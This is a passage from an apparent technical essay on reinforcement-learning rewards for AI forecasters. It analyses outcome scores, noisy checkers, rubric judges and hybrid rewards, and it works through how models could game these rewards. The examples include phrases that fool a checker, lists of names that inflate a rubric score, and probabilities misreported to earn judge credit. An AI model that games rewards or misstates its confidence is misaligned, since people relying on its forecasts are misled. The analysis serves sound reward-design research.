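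Wei and colleagues also ran this comparison on 35 questions, with the same model and the same limit on tool calls. Between four days and one day before resolution, Milkyway's score rose by 14.0 points, compared with 6.0 for the version with free-form notes and 0.9 for the version with no memory, so fresher news and repeated attempts explain only part of the improvement. On 28 questions from the next day, Milkyway gained 9 to 11 points more than the version with no memory, with each of three underlying models. Both samples are small, and Wei and colleagues did not measure whether lessons from one question help with another.

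Milkyway doesn't yet use later evidence as a training target, because it edits a text file rather than the model's weights. A developer could do so by scoring the model's Monday forecast against its Thursday forecast, made when more evidence is available. Rewards would then arrive within days, even for distant events. But a model that answered 50% on both days would get a perfect score. To prevent this, the later forecast would have to come from something the model can't influence, such as a separate forecaster or a market, or the reward would still have to include the final outcome.

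### Chance in the event and error in the checker

Rewards can also be noisy because the program that checks the answer makes mistakes. Such mistakes are common even in mathematics, where the right answer isn't a matter of chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct.

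Such errors can be corrected on average if their rates are known. Let ρ₀ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ₁ the share of right answers that it rejects. Cai and colleagues replace the recorded reward R, which is 1 or 0, with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

If ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.2, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.14. The checker accepts right answers 80% of the time, so they earn 1 on average. It accepts wrong answers 10% of the time, so they earn 0 on average. These averages are the same as they would be with a perfect checker.

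Standard GRPO would undo this correction. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO cancels both when it subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in the update without this normalization.

The formula also amplifies noise when the two error rates add up to nearly 1. A second method avoids this and needs only ρ₁. It multiplies the update by ρ₁ for an accepted answer and by ρ₁ − 1 for a rejected one, here +0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier then averages 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the update still points in the right direction. To estimate ρ₁ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. In their experiments on mathematics problems, both corrections performed nearly as well as training with clean rewards, and the second was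 more stable when the noise was heavy. The proofs assume that the error rates are the same for every answer, an assumption that fails if a model learns phrases that fool the checker. Other groups have developed similar corrections, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys this work.

Checker errors also occur in forecasting, for instance when a program misreads a news report and records the wrong outcome. If the program records 5% of "yes" outcomes as "no" and 5% of "no" outcomes as "yes", it will record "yes" only 94% of the time for events with a true probability of 0.99, and a model trained on those records will learn to answer 0.94. The first formula would fix this because it restores the correct average outcome, and the forecast with the best expected Brier score depends only on that average.

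Correcting wrongly recorded outcomes can't remove chance from the event itself. When a bill with a 70% chance of passing fails, "no" is the correct record. A developer who treated the failure as a false rejection, meaning a "yes" wrongly recorded as a "no", would need to know that such failures happen 30% of the time, which is what the model is trying to learn. A perfect correction would also turn every such failure into a "yes" and teach the model to answer 100%.

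### Events with few precedents

Averaging works in football because the game repeats under fixed rules. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) identifies the combination of noisy outcomes and too few similar events as one of the main obstacles to training forecasters.

Suppose the bill's true chance of passing is 0.7. A developer might find 400 past bills that reached the same stage, half of which passed, or six with nearly the same balance of declared votes. The 400 bills give a steady target of about 0.5, with a squared bias of 0.04. The six may give a target with no bias, but its variance is 0.035. Neither target is clearly better, and in practice the developer wouldn't know the bias.

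There are no past cases to count for the first commercial fusion power station. A developer could count other first-of-a-kind power stations, or other announcements by energy start-ups, and would probably get very different rates. Choosing between them takes the same kind of judgement that a better target was supposed to make unnecessary. A market may provide a probability for a prominent question, but many questions have no market or one with little trading.

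An outcome reward doesn't need a class of similar cases, because its noise can average out over thousands of unrelated questions. It can therefore be used for one-off events, though each result still arrives late and provides little information by itself. An earlier signal about the forecast of a one-off event has to come from the search and reasoning behind it.

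## Training on reasoning scores alone

A judge can score a rollout as soon as the model finishes it, however long the event takes to resolve. Some developers have therefore removed outcomes from the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes two forecasting models, both called DeepForecaster, that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained with a reward based only on search and reasoning.

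### Why leave outcomes out?

The obvious advantage of training on reasoning scores alone is speed. A model can be rewarded the same day for a forecast about next year's budget or about 2040. Using unresolved questions also removes most of the risk of leaked answers, so the model can practise on the live web. DeepForecaster took questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, used a language model to write more from a pool of about 800 web sources, and trained on them before they resolved.

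A reasoning score also isn't affected by luck. In the earlier example of the bill, a competent judge that doesn't know the result will prefer the careful rollout every time, not just seven times in ten. In 150 rollouts from existing models, the researchers found that forecasts based on faulty reasoning were right about as often as the rest, so checking only whether the forecasts were right would not have exposed the errors.

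Outcomes also give little detail. Ye and colleagues get more training signal from each outcome by having the model forecast the same event on several dates, which worked better than training on a single date. But all the searches behind a forecast still get the same reward. If the forecast is about a bill, a judge can score how the model read the bill separately from how it counted votes. The DeepForecaster paper proves that well-calibrated scores for each stage would make training less noisy.

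Training on reasoning scores alone is worthwhile only if the rubric rewards habits that lead to better forecasts, and nothing in the reward tests whether it does. A mistaken criterion pushes the model the same way on every question, so the damage grows with more training, whereas luck in how questions resolve averages out over enough of them.

### Dividing the research into segments

In ReAct, the standard set-up for research agents, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls in one growing text. After dozens of searches, old and repeated results crowd that text. The DeepForecaster models can search and read web pages like other agents, but they also have a fold tool. When a model finishes a line of inquiry, it calls this tool and records in a notebook its current probabilities and the reasons for them, the evidence, its past searches, and what to look for next. The software then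 deletes the raw search results, and the model continues with only the question and the notebook.

In one published rollout, the model had to forecast whether Campbell's, the soup company, would report adjusted earnings above $0.39 a share the next day. It found that analysts expected $0.39 or $0.40, that they had lowered their estimates over three months, and that one research service did not expect the company to beat those estimates. The model put the probability at 34% and submitted that figure after another round of searches turned up nothing important.

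Each stretch of work between folds is a segment, and the judge scores every segment separately.

The model also has to learn when to stop. Suppose successive segments improve the expected score by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and each carries an effort penalty of 0.015. The model should stop after the second segment, because the third would add less than its penalty. The researchers prove that an idealised version of PPO would make the model increasingly likely to stop there, until it almost always did. The proof assumes that the exact value of each further segment is available during training, but the actual reward includes neither that value nor an explicit effort penalty. It relies on the judge to give repetitive searching lower scores.

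### The SEIPH rubric

The judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, applies a rubric named SEIPH after its five dimensions. Each dimension has three criteria, which the judge scores 0, 1 or 2.

| Dimension | What the three criteria reward |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast; specific queries that cover the main unknowns; stopping or changing direction when results repeat |
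| Evidence | Identifiable and authoritative sources; current facts about the right event; not counting rumours or copies of one report as independent support |
| Inference | Keeping facts, other people's forecasts and the model's own conclusions apart; considering the main rival scenario; explaining how present evidence leads to the outcome |
| Probability | An order of options that follows the evidence; a size anchored in a base rate, a market price or explicit scenarios; revisions in proportion to what is new |
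| History | A notebook that matches what the model found; keeps conflicts and uncertainty; and passes on what the next segment needs |

A segment's reward is its points divided by the 30 available. A segment that scores 5 for search, 4 for evidence, 4 for inference, 5 for probability and 6 for history totals 24 points, for a reward of 0.8. If the segment contains a fatal error, its reward is −1 regardless of its points. The judge looks for five such errors: a fabricated or untraceable fact, a distorted notebook, a drift to the wrong event or date, the use of a leaked outcome, and invalid probabilities.

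The penalty is severe enough to rule out most shortcuts that risk a fatal error. Suppose a habit would raise a segment's score from 0.7 to 0.8 but causes a fatal error with probability f. The segment's expected reward is then 0.8(1 − f) − f, or 0.8 − 1.8f, so the habit increases expected reward only if f is below about 5.6%.

With GRPO, a fatal error in one rollout also affects what the model learns from the others in the group. Suppose four comparable segments score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and −1, the last because of a fatal error. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the 0.8 segment has an advantage of +0.71 and the 0.6 segment has +0.44, so training reinforces both, the better one about 1.6 times as strongly. If the fourth score were 0.7, they would get +1.41 and −1.41, and training would discourage the weaker one. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't create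 overconfidence here the way it does with outcome rewards, because the reasoning score doesn't change with the outcome.

Some of the judge's instructions prevent obvious side effects. A model that keeps its forecast unchanged can get full marks for updating if it found no reason to revise, since otherwise it would learn to revise just to score well. The judge also must not treat a fact in an inherited notebook as invented merely because the software has deleted the source, so it has to catch any distortion in the segment where the model writes it.

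The rubric is weakest at scoring the forecast probability, which the Brier score measures. Only three of the fifteen criteria concern the probability, and a scale from 0 to 2 is coarse. If the evidence could support anything from 60% to 80%, a model whose estimate is 70% may lose nothing by reporting 80%. Under a Brier reward, it would lose 0.01 on average.

The Campbell's forecast has an error of about this size. The model used a mean of $0.39 for earnings, with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 cents, and put the chance of at least $0.40 at 30% to 35%. But the question rounds earnings to the nearest cent, so anything from $0.395 up counts as at least $0.40. With that threshold, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 42% or 43%. A judge would have to redo the calculation to notice the error, and the rest of the reasoning looks sensible.

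### Results on new questions

The researchers started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 4,730 example segments from 1,646 questions to teach it to use the fold tool. They used GLM-5.2 to screen these examples for fabricated facts and similar errors, but did not select them by whether the forecast was right. They then ran reinforcement learning on 680 questions, with four rollouts per question, training one copy of the model with PPO and another with GRPO.

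The researchers finished training by August 25, 2026 and tested on later questions. ForecastBench draws on prediction markets and on data series such as daily temperatures. Polymarket-Sim, which the researchers built, uses heavily traded Polymarket questions that resolve the next day. The table also includes two models trained on a single rubric score for the whole rollout. Their Polymarket-Sim Brier scores are the market's score plus each model's reported shortfall against it.

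| Forecaster | ForecastBench Brier score (229 questions) | Polymarket-Sim Brier score (126 questions) | Right side of 50% on Polymarket-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ReAct | 0.198 | 0.221 | 88 of 126 |
| ReAct, PPO with one score per rollout | 0.197 | about 0.238 | 82 |
| ReAct, GRPO with one score per rollout | 0.179 | about 0.162 | 93 |
| Untrained, with fold tool | not tested | 0.193 | 90 |
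| Fold tool and fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.162 | 98 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 97 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 97 |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 | 103 |

Reinforcement learning with PPO improved the ForecastBench score from 0.192 to 0.151 and the Polymarket-Sim score from 0.162 to 0.147. How much of this could be chance? The main results come without margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. If two models forecast p₁ and p₂ on a question with outcome y, their Brier scores differ by

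(p₁ − y)² − (p₂ − y)² = (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 2y).

The second factor, twice the error of the midpoint between their forecasts, is typically about 0.8 at this level of accuracy. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.2 to 0.3, the difference in their scores on a single question has a spread of about 0.16 to 0.24. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.011 to 0.016 over 229 independent questions and 0.014 to 0.021 over 126.

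The ForecastBench gain of 0.041 is therefore 2.6 to 3.9 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. But the questions are not fully independent, since a warm week in France could settle several questions about French weather stations at once. If the 229 questions carry as much information as 115 independent ones, the gain is only 1.8 to 2.7 standard errors. The gain is still more likely than not to be real.

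The Polymarket-Sim gain of 0.015 is at most about one standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, 30% to 50% of the time. The model's remaining 0.013 gap to the market is no more certain. DeepForecaster-PPO also got one fewer question on the right side of 50% than the model did before reinforcement learning.

The two tests also differ in which stage produced most of the improvement. The fold tool and fine-tuning account for 0.059 of the total improvement of 0.074 on Polymarket-Sim, but only 0.006 of 0.047 on ForecastBench. A real difference between the kinds of question could explain this, but so could noise. For GRPO, the gains from the reinforcement learning stage were 0.016 and 0.002, neither distinguishable from chance.

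FutureX, a weekly contest, adds little support for reinforcement learning with PPO. Averaged over three weeks in September 2026, DeepForecaster-PPO scored 81.14% on the easiest level, the same as the fine-tuned model, and did slightly worse than that model on the second level. GRPO raised the second-level score from 67.85 to 73.54. Each level had only a little over 50 questions over the three weeks. Across all four levels, the average score was 44.9 before reinforcement learning, 46.5 after PPO and 47.4 after GRPO. Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, averaged 53.0.

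*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* puts more weight on the comparison with larger models. DeepForecaster-PPO scored 0.151 on ForecastBench, where Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.175, and 0.147 on Polymarket-Sim, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.153 (lower is better). However, the larger models used ReAct without the fold tool, and that tool alone had improved the untrained 35-billion-parameter model by 0.028 on Polymarket-Sim, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The more interesting result may be that DeepForecaster-PPO also beat its own judge, GLM-5.2, which scored 0.174 on Polymarket-Sim. A judge can be useful without being the better forecaster, although GLM-5.2 also lacked the fold tool.

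DeepForecaster-PPO's confidence looks well founded. It gave one side more than 90% on 26 Polymarket-Sim questions and was right every time. The untrained model was right on only 77% of the questions where it gave one side more than 80%. A forecaster with a true success rate of 90% would still get 26 out of 26 about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but does not prove near-perfect accuracy.

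Some of the improvement may come from consulting markets. The rubric accepts a market price as an anchor for a probability, and the models could look prices up. Asked whether a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode, DeepForecaster-GRPO first answered 4% because the word is uncommon. It raised its forecast to 94% after finding that a central character was half-leprechaun and that "yes" had a high price on Polymarket. A character did say the word. This is sensible research, but a model that only copied prices would score about 0.134 on Polymarket-Sim and beat every model in the study.

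Better use of evidence may also have contributed. DeepForecaster-PPO initially gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a given week, after finding a reported high of $189.33. It later found that only prices after the market's creation counted, and that a market price favoured "no", and it lowered its forecast to 45%. The stock didn't reach the target in the period that counted. Across the 229 ForecastBench questions, this model's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first fold to 0.160 at the last. DeepForecaster-GRPO's forecasts became more confident over the same folds, but its score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

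### One score for the whole rollout

The same rubric did much less for PPO when the judge gave one score to an entire ReAct rollout. The ForecastBench score barely changed, from 0.198 for the untrained model to 0.197. Accuracy on Polymarket-Sim fell from 69.84% to 65.08%, or from 88 correct answers to 82. There is no sign that the rubric helped, though the fall in accuracy could easily be chance. If the two models' forecasts were on opposite sides of 50% for 20 or 30 questions, a net difference of six correct answers in either direction would be unremarkable.

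PPO may have had too little data to train its value function. Four rollouts for each of 680 questions give only 2,720 scores when each rollout is scored as a whole. Scoring each segment would give roughly 12,800 if the rollouts averaged about 4.7 segments, as the fine-tuned model's did on FutureX. GRPO has no value function to train. Even with a single score per rollout, it improved under ReAct to 0.179 on ForecastBench and about 0.162 on Polymarket-Sim.

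The researchers conclude that segments provide a useful basis for rubric training. Their evidence is much stronger for PPO than for GRPO, where the fold tool, the fine-tuning and the segment scores together improved the two results by only about 0.003 and 0.002. Even for PPO, the study changed all three at once. To isolate the effect of the segment scores, it would also have needed to train the fine-tuned model, with its fold tool, using one score per rollout.

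The DeepForecaster paper reports no model trained on outcomes, or on a mixture of outcomes and rubric scores. It therefore offers some evidence that training on rubric scores can improve a forecaster, but none that it works better than training on the Brier score. Ye and colleagues improved a model's forecasts by training on outcomes, but they used a different starting model and different questions. A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. The DeepForecaster training questions resolved after training, and the ones the language model wrote resolved within a week of the forecast. The researchers could have another copy of the fine-tuned model forecast similar questions, wait for the answers, and then train it with the negative Brier score as the reward.

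### Choosing a rubric by its record

SEIPH reflects its designers' views of good forecasting and weights each dimension equally. A developer could instead select criteria that good forecasters are found to meet. In a sponsored press release for EchoZ-1.0, the forecasting model in its Echo system, UniPat AI (2026) claims to do something like this. UniPat calls the method Automated Rubric Search, and *Echo*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, explains it.

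Language models first write candidate rubrics. The search applies each candidate to the reasoning of different models and ranks the models by their scores. It then compares this ranking with their ranking by forecasting results, and revises the candidates to bring the two closer together. The search runs separately for each domain. One criterion, "Multi-Factor Causal Synthesis", gives 1 to 5 points for how well the reasoning combines several causes. According to UniPat, the best rubric for politics has 20 dimensions.

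The ranking by results is an Elo rating, as in chess, computed from forecasts on resolved questions. Echo therefore uses outcomes to choose the rubric rather than to reward each rollout, and the judge can still score a new forecast before the event. This compromise is appealing because one lucky forecast has little effect on a ranking built from many questions. But UniPat AI also says the evaluation criteria cover "outcome alignment" as well as reasoning, so outcomes may also enter the training reward directly.

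The published results are weak evidence that the method works. In March 2026, EchoZ-1.0 led UniPat's own leaderboard with 1034.2 points, against 1032.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons. UniPat also ran five trading agents on the model for a week, and four of them made money. In its release, UniPat gives no result for the same model trained without the selected rubrics.

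A model can beat human traders on most questions without giving better probabilities. Machine Heart reports that EchoZ had a better Brier score than the market on 63.2% of political questions, and on 57.9% of those where the market's confidence was between 55% and 70%. If market prices in that range are accurate, the favourite wins 55% to 70% of the time. A model that was always slightly more confident in the favourite than the market would then score better on 55% to 70% of those questions, but its average Brier score would be worse than the market's.

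The search could also pick a poor rubric by chance. If it ranks the 12 models on the leaderboard, an irrelevant rubric has about a 1% chance of a rank correlation above roughly 0.67 with the true order. Among 100 unrelated candidates, the chance that at least one exceeds that threshold is 63%. Testing the chosen rubric on new models would expose such flukes.

A high correlation across models between reasoning scores and forecast accuracy could mislead, even if it held for new models. Stronger models tend to write clearer explanations and also forecast better, so a rubric that measured only clarity might rank them correctly. But GRPO compares several rollouts by the same model on the same question, so the rubric has to rank those rollouts, and the one with the clearest explanation need not have the best forecast.

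## Ways to combine the two scores, and when honest probabilities stay optimal

A developer can include both outcomes and reasoning scores in the reward. Under a Brier score alone, a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If the reward also includes a judge's score for reasoning, reporting a different probability may give a higher expected reward, depending on how the developer combines the two scores.

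### The case for a mixture

In a July 2025 position paper, Lee and colleagues argue for adding reasoning scores because of what they call the simple reward structure problem. A model can rarely solve a hard mathematics problem without sound intermediate steps, but a forecaster can answer 95% with no evidence, turn out to be right and receive almost the full reward. If that happens often enough, training does little to improve the model's searches or reasoning.

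They propose two extra rewards. One is a judge's score for the reasoning. Developers could make this score more reliable by having experts compare pairs of rationales and training a reward model on their choices. The other is a reward for forecasting related questions well. A model that forecasts an election could also forecast whether a candidate will lead the October polls, or whether two candidates will form an alliance. A model that understands the race should do well on all of these, while one that guessed the winner probably won't.

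Lee and colleagues report no experiments in the paper, and their concern that long training on outcomes pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100% now looks weaker. Under a proper scoring rule, unjustified extreme forecasts lower the average score unless the model has memorised the answers. Much of the drift towards extremes came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which developers can remove without adding a judge.

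The argument from luck holds up better, since a judge can often tell a lucky guess from a well-supported forecast.

Related questions are the safer of the two proposals. Each has its own forecast and outcome, so adding up their Brier scores keeps the honest probability optimal on every question. Lee and colleagues also suggest writing some of these questions in hindsight, about events that turned out to influence the result. This is riskier because the questions would mostly concern things that did happen, and a model could learn to answer "yes".

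### Adding the scores

The simplest hybrid reward adds the rubric score s, which runs from 0 to 1, to the negative Brier score:

R = −(p − y)² + w × s,

where w is the rubric weight. If the true probability is q, the expected reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + w × s.

When the judge's score doesn't depend on the forecast, the last term is the same for every p, and the best forecast is still q. When it does depend on the forecast, write it as s(p) and its slope as s′(p). Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(p − q) + w × s′(p) = 0, so the best forecast is

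p = q + (w/2) × s′(p).

A judge that rewards decisive conclusions might score an 80% forecast 0.1 higher than a 70% forecast, a slope of 1. If the judge's score has a weight of 0.2, a model whose honest estimate is 70% maximizes its expected reward by reporting 80%. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01 but adds 0.02 through the judge's score. If the judge rewarded caution instead, with a slope of −1, the best report would be 60%.

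Such small bonuses can cause these large shifts because the expected Brier penalty is almost flat near the honest probability. Moving a forecast 2 percentage points away from it raises the expected penalty by only 0.0004. On a 30-point rubric such as SEIPH, with a weight of 0.2, one extra point adds 0.0067 to the reward, enough to offset the penalty for moving the forecast by up to 8 percentage points.

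Making the outcome count for more than the rubric doesn't solve this. *Genesis* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, adds scores for the answer, the reasoning and the format, and gives the answer the largest weight. When answers are either right or wrong, a right answer with the worst reasoning still outscores a wrong one with the best, provided their formatting is equal. But a forecaster can give up a little accuracy for a slightly higher rubric score. With an outcome weight of 1 and a rubric weight of 0.9, if the rubric score changed with the forecast at a slope of 1, the forecast with the highest expected reward would move by 45 percentage points.

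Adding a term to the reward doesn't change which probability is best to state, as long as the term doesn't depend on that probability. This is why Damani and colleagues could add a point for a correct answer in RLCR and keep honest confidence optimal. On a set of multi-step factual questions, their 7-billion-parameter model had an average calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% for the RLCR model and 63.0% for the other.

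Their proof that the method works requires a bounded score. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with probability a of being right has an expected reward of

a + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a)

at the honest confidence. For a = 0.5 this is −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The model would therefore do better to name an absurd answer unless its best guess had about a 65% chance of being right.

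On yes/no questions, where the model gives a probability without choosing an answer to name, adding the judge's score to a logarithmic score makes the best forecast p = q + w × s′(p) × p(1 − p). The advantage of the logarithmic score is that the judge's score shifts the best forecast less as the forecast nears 0 or 1. With the same weight and slope as before, a model that believes 70% does best to report 74%, and one that believes 95% does best to report 96%. Under the Brier score, the model that believes 95% would do best to report 100%. Part of the difference is scale, since the logarithmic score penalises errors more heavily. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that, when models are trained on outcomes alone, strictly proper scores agree on the best forecast but can give different learning signals before the model reaches it.

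#### When a rubric does no harm

A judge's rubric score can depend on the forecast without distorting it, if a model can get a perfect score whatever probability it gives. Ye and colleagues make the same argument about their format penalties, with perfect formatting in place of a perfect rubric score.

The condition is much harder to meet with a rubric than with a format check. An honest forecast must be able to earn full marks whether it is 3% or 50%, and a criterion such as "reaches a clear conclusion" prevents a 50% forecast from earning them. Even a sensible criterion can fail to meet the condition. SEIPH gives credit for explaining how present evidence leads to the outcome, which is probably easier to do convincingly at 90% than at 50%.

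A developer could test for this problem by choosing questions that justify different probabilities, asking a model to write the best rationale it can for each probability, and comparing the top scores. Hiding the final probability from the judge would remove the score's most direct dependence on it. But the judge then couldn't check whether the probability follows from the evidence, and phrases such as "very likely" would still roughly reveal it.

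The research behind the best forecasts must also be able to get full marks. In the earlier set of questions, where half the events have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.5, finding the evidence that separates them improves the expected Brier score by 0.04. Suppose a messy search finds that evidence and scores 0.7 on the rubric, while a tidy search misses it and scores 1. If the rubric score has a weight of 0.2, the tidy search gains 0.06 on the rubric and loses only 0.04 on the outcome. Training would then favour a model that honestly reports 70% on every question and never finds the useful evidence, even if the judge ignores the forecast.

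Even where a rationale for 50% can earn full marks, a model that can't yet write one that good may more easily change the probability than improve the rationale.

### Multiplying the scores

Multiplication appeals to developers who want good reasoning to count only to the extent that it comes with a good forecast. It is easy to get backwards. If the reward is the rubric score times the negative Brier score,

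R = −s × (p − y)²,

then an honest 70% forecast has an expected reward of −0.21 with perfect reasoning, −0.042 with a rubric score of 0.2, and 0 with a rubric score of 0. The worst reasoning earns the most, because multiplying a penalty by a small number shrinks the penalty.

Adding 1 to the Brier term first fixes the direction:

R = s × [1 − (p − y)²].

The average reward for the honest 70% forecast is now 0.79 × s, so it always increases with better reasoning. For a fixed rubric score, the honest probability is still the best report. When the scores are multiplied, the constant determines whether the model learns to reason well or badly. It would make no difference if they were added, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

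A judge that favours some probabilities weakens the incentive for honesty more when the two scores are multiplied than when they are added. Suppose the judge's score s equals the forecast, so that 70% gets 0.7 and 100% gets 1. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects a reward of 0.553 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%. Multiplying by 1 + 0.2s instead of s limits the judge's influence, and the report with the highest expected reward falls from 100% to about 77%.

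Multiplication also makes it more important to hide the outcome from the judge. Suppose a judge that knows the result gives the same rationale 0.9 if the event happened and 0.6 if it didn't, much as Baron and Hershey's students did with the surgeon's decision. The two outcomes now carry different weights, and the best forecast is

p = (q × 0.9) / [q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.6],

which is 78% for a true probability of 70%. Had the developer added the scores instead, this particular bias would not have moved the forecast, because the judge's extra 0.3 would arrive whatever the model had reported.

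### Different multipliers for gains and losses

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, use two formulas to train a model that picks stocks. One is plain addition, r + 2s, where r is the return relative to the market and s is a judge's score for how well the evidence, the reasoning and the decision fit together. The other multiplies, with a different factor for gains and losses:

- if r is positive, the reward is r × (0.5 + s)
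- if r is zero or negative, the reward is r × (2 − s)

When the reasoning is worthless, profits are halved and losses are doubled. When it is perfect, profits are multiplied by 1.5 and losses are unchanged. Better reasoning therefore raises the reward in both cases, which avoids the backwards incentive of simple multiplication. Sun and colleagues argue that halving lucky profits also cuts their contribution to training variance to a quarter. By the same arithmetic, doubling losses quadruples their contribution, which Sun and colleagues treat as a useful penalty for hallucinated reasoning.

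The formula changes which bets are worth taking. A bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 1 has an expected value of 0, but its expected reward is 0.25 with perfect reasoning and −0.75 with worthless reasoning. A trader trained this way would learn to take bets with no expected profit when it can argue for them well.

*Trade-R1* applies the formula only to returns. The following adaptation to probabilities, and its derivation, are original here. A forecast needs a score that can be positive or negative, and a natural choice is its gain over answering 50%:

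g = 0.25 − (p − y)².

Take a forecast of at least 50%. If the event happens, g is positive, and if it doesn't, g is negative, so the expected reward is

q(0.5 + s)[0.25 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)(2 − s)[0.25 − p²].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

q(0.5 + s)(1 − p) = (1 − q)(2 − s)p,

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × (0.5 + s)/(2 − s).

The odds that maximize expected reward are the honest odds multiplied by (0.5 + s)/(2 − s), where s is the rubric score. For a true probability of 60%, the honest odds are 1.5. With a perfect rubric score, the best odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a forecast of about 69%. With a rubric score of 0, the formula gives 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a forecast of about 27%, but the formula only covers forecasts of 50% or more. Within that range, expected reward falls as the forecast rises, so the best forecast is 50%. The matching calculation for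 forecasts below 50% also gives 50% as the best forecast.

| True probability | Best report, rubric score 0 | Best report, rubric score 0.75 | Best report, rubric score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% or 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 69% | 90% | 93% |

Only a rubric score of 0.75 leaves forecasts honest, since that is where the two multipliers are equal. The reason is easier to see with the reward in another form:

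R = 1.25g + (s − 0.75) × (the size of g, ignoring its sign).

The first part is a proper score. The second rewards a well-rated model for making g large in either direction, and g is larger for bolder forecasts. Training would therefore make the forecasts steadily more overconfident as it improved the reasoning. If an event's true probability were 50%, a perfectly argued forecast would earn the highest expected reward at 40% or 60%.

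This is a bad reward for a forecaster, even if it might suit a trader. Using the same multiplier for gains and losses would make honest probabilities optimal again for any fixed rubric score, but it would punish the best-reasoned forecasts most when they are unlucky.

### Reasoning credit only for correct answers

A gate rewards reasoning only when the outcome is good. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the usual reason for this, which is that checks of the final answer are reliable but reveal little about individual steps, while learned scores for those steps are more detailed but biased and can be gamed.

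Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, tested this on questions that require a model to connect facts scattered through about 128,000 tokens of text. They built 2,815 questions by following eight links between Wikipedia articles, so they knew which people, places and things a full chain of reasoning should mention. The rubric score is the share of these that appear in the response, divided by the highest share in the group. A correct answer earns

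0.7 + 0.3 × (rubric score),

and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer with half the best rollout's share of names therefore earns 0.85. Without the gate, a wrong answer that listed every name would earn 0.3.

The table shows average scores on five tests of long-document reasoning, all for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Outcome only | 53.7 |
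| Outcome plus rubric for every response | 57.1 |
| Outcome plus rubric for correct answers only | 59.0 |

Adding the rubric produced most of the improvement, and the gate contributed another 1.9 points. During training, the ungated model scored lower than the gated one on both outcomes and the rubric, but its total reward was higher because it also received credit for wrong answers. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ungated model was learning to list names from the text.

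The size of the benefit is uncertain. Lin and colleagues report each model's best checkpoint and ran three of the five tests only once. Adding the gated rubric to outcome training gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points with two other models, of 8 and 30 billion parameters. This rubric is unusually easy to inflate because a model can score well by repeating names. A gate may therefore add less to a rubric that a careful judge applies.

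By contrast, *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives a model process credit for any intermediate result that passes a check, even if the model never submits a valid answer. Its reward is w × outcome + (1 − w) × process, where w is the weight on the outcome. Long tasks that end in failure can therefore still provide useful feedback. A forecasting developer who copied this reward would need a separate penalty for missing forecasts. If the outcome reward were the negated Brier score and a missing forecast received 0, skipping a forecast would score better than making any forecast except a perfect one, which also scores 0.

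#### What a gate would do to forecasts

A wrong answer in *LongTraceRL* means that the model made a mistake, but a 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, so a developer has to decide which forecasts count as correct. One option is to add the rubric credit to the negative Brier score only when the forecast is on the correct side of 50%. Honest forecasts stay optimal for a fixed rubric score, because the credit doesn't depend on the exact probability within each side, and the more likely side earns the credit more often.

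A stricter gate could reward misreporting. If the credit required a forecast within 20 percentage points of the outcome, a model whose actual estimate was 70% could never earn it by reporting that estimate. Reporting 80% instead would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.01 but, with perfect reasoning and a weight of 0.2, earn 0.14 in expected credit.

Even the honest version loses much of the benefit of a reasoning score. In the example of the bill that failed by one vote, the careful rollout gave a 70% chance of passing and the careless one 10%, with rubric scores of 1 and 1/6. On the outcome alone, the careless rollout scores 0.48 higher. Adding the rubric to both with a weight of 0.2 cuts its lead to 0.31. With the gate, only the careless rollout gets any rubric credit, and its lead grows to 0.51. The careful rollout would still score higher on average over many such bills. But the judge's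 score was supposed to be free of luck, and with the gate it depends on whether two supporters catch their train.

### Keeping only the rubrics that predict success

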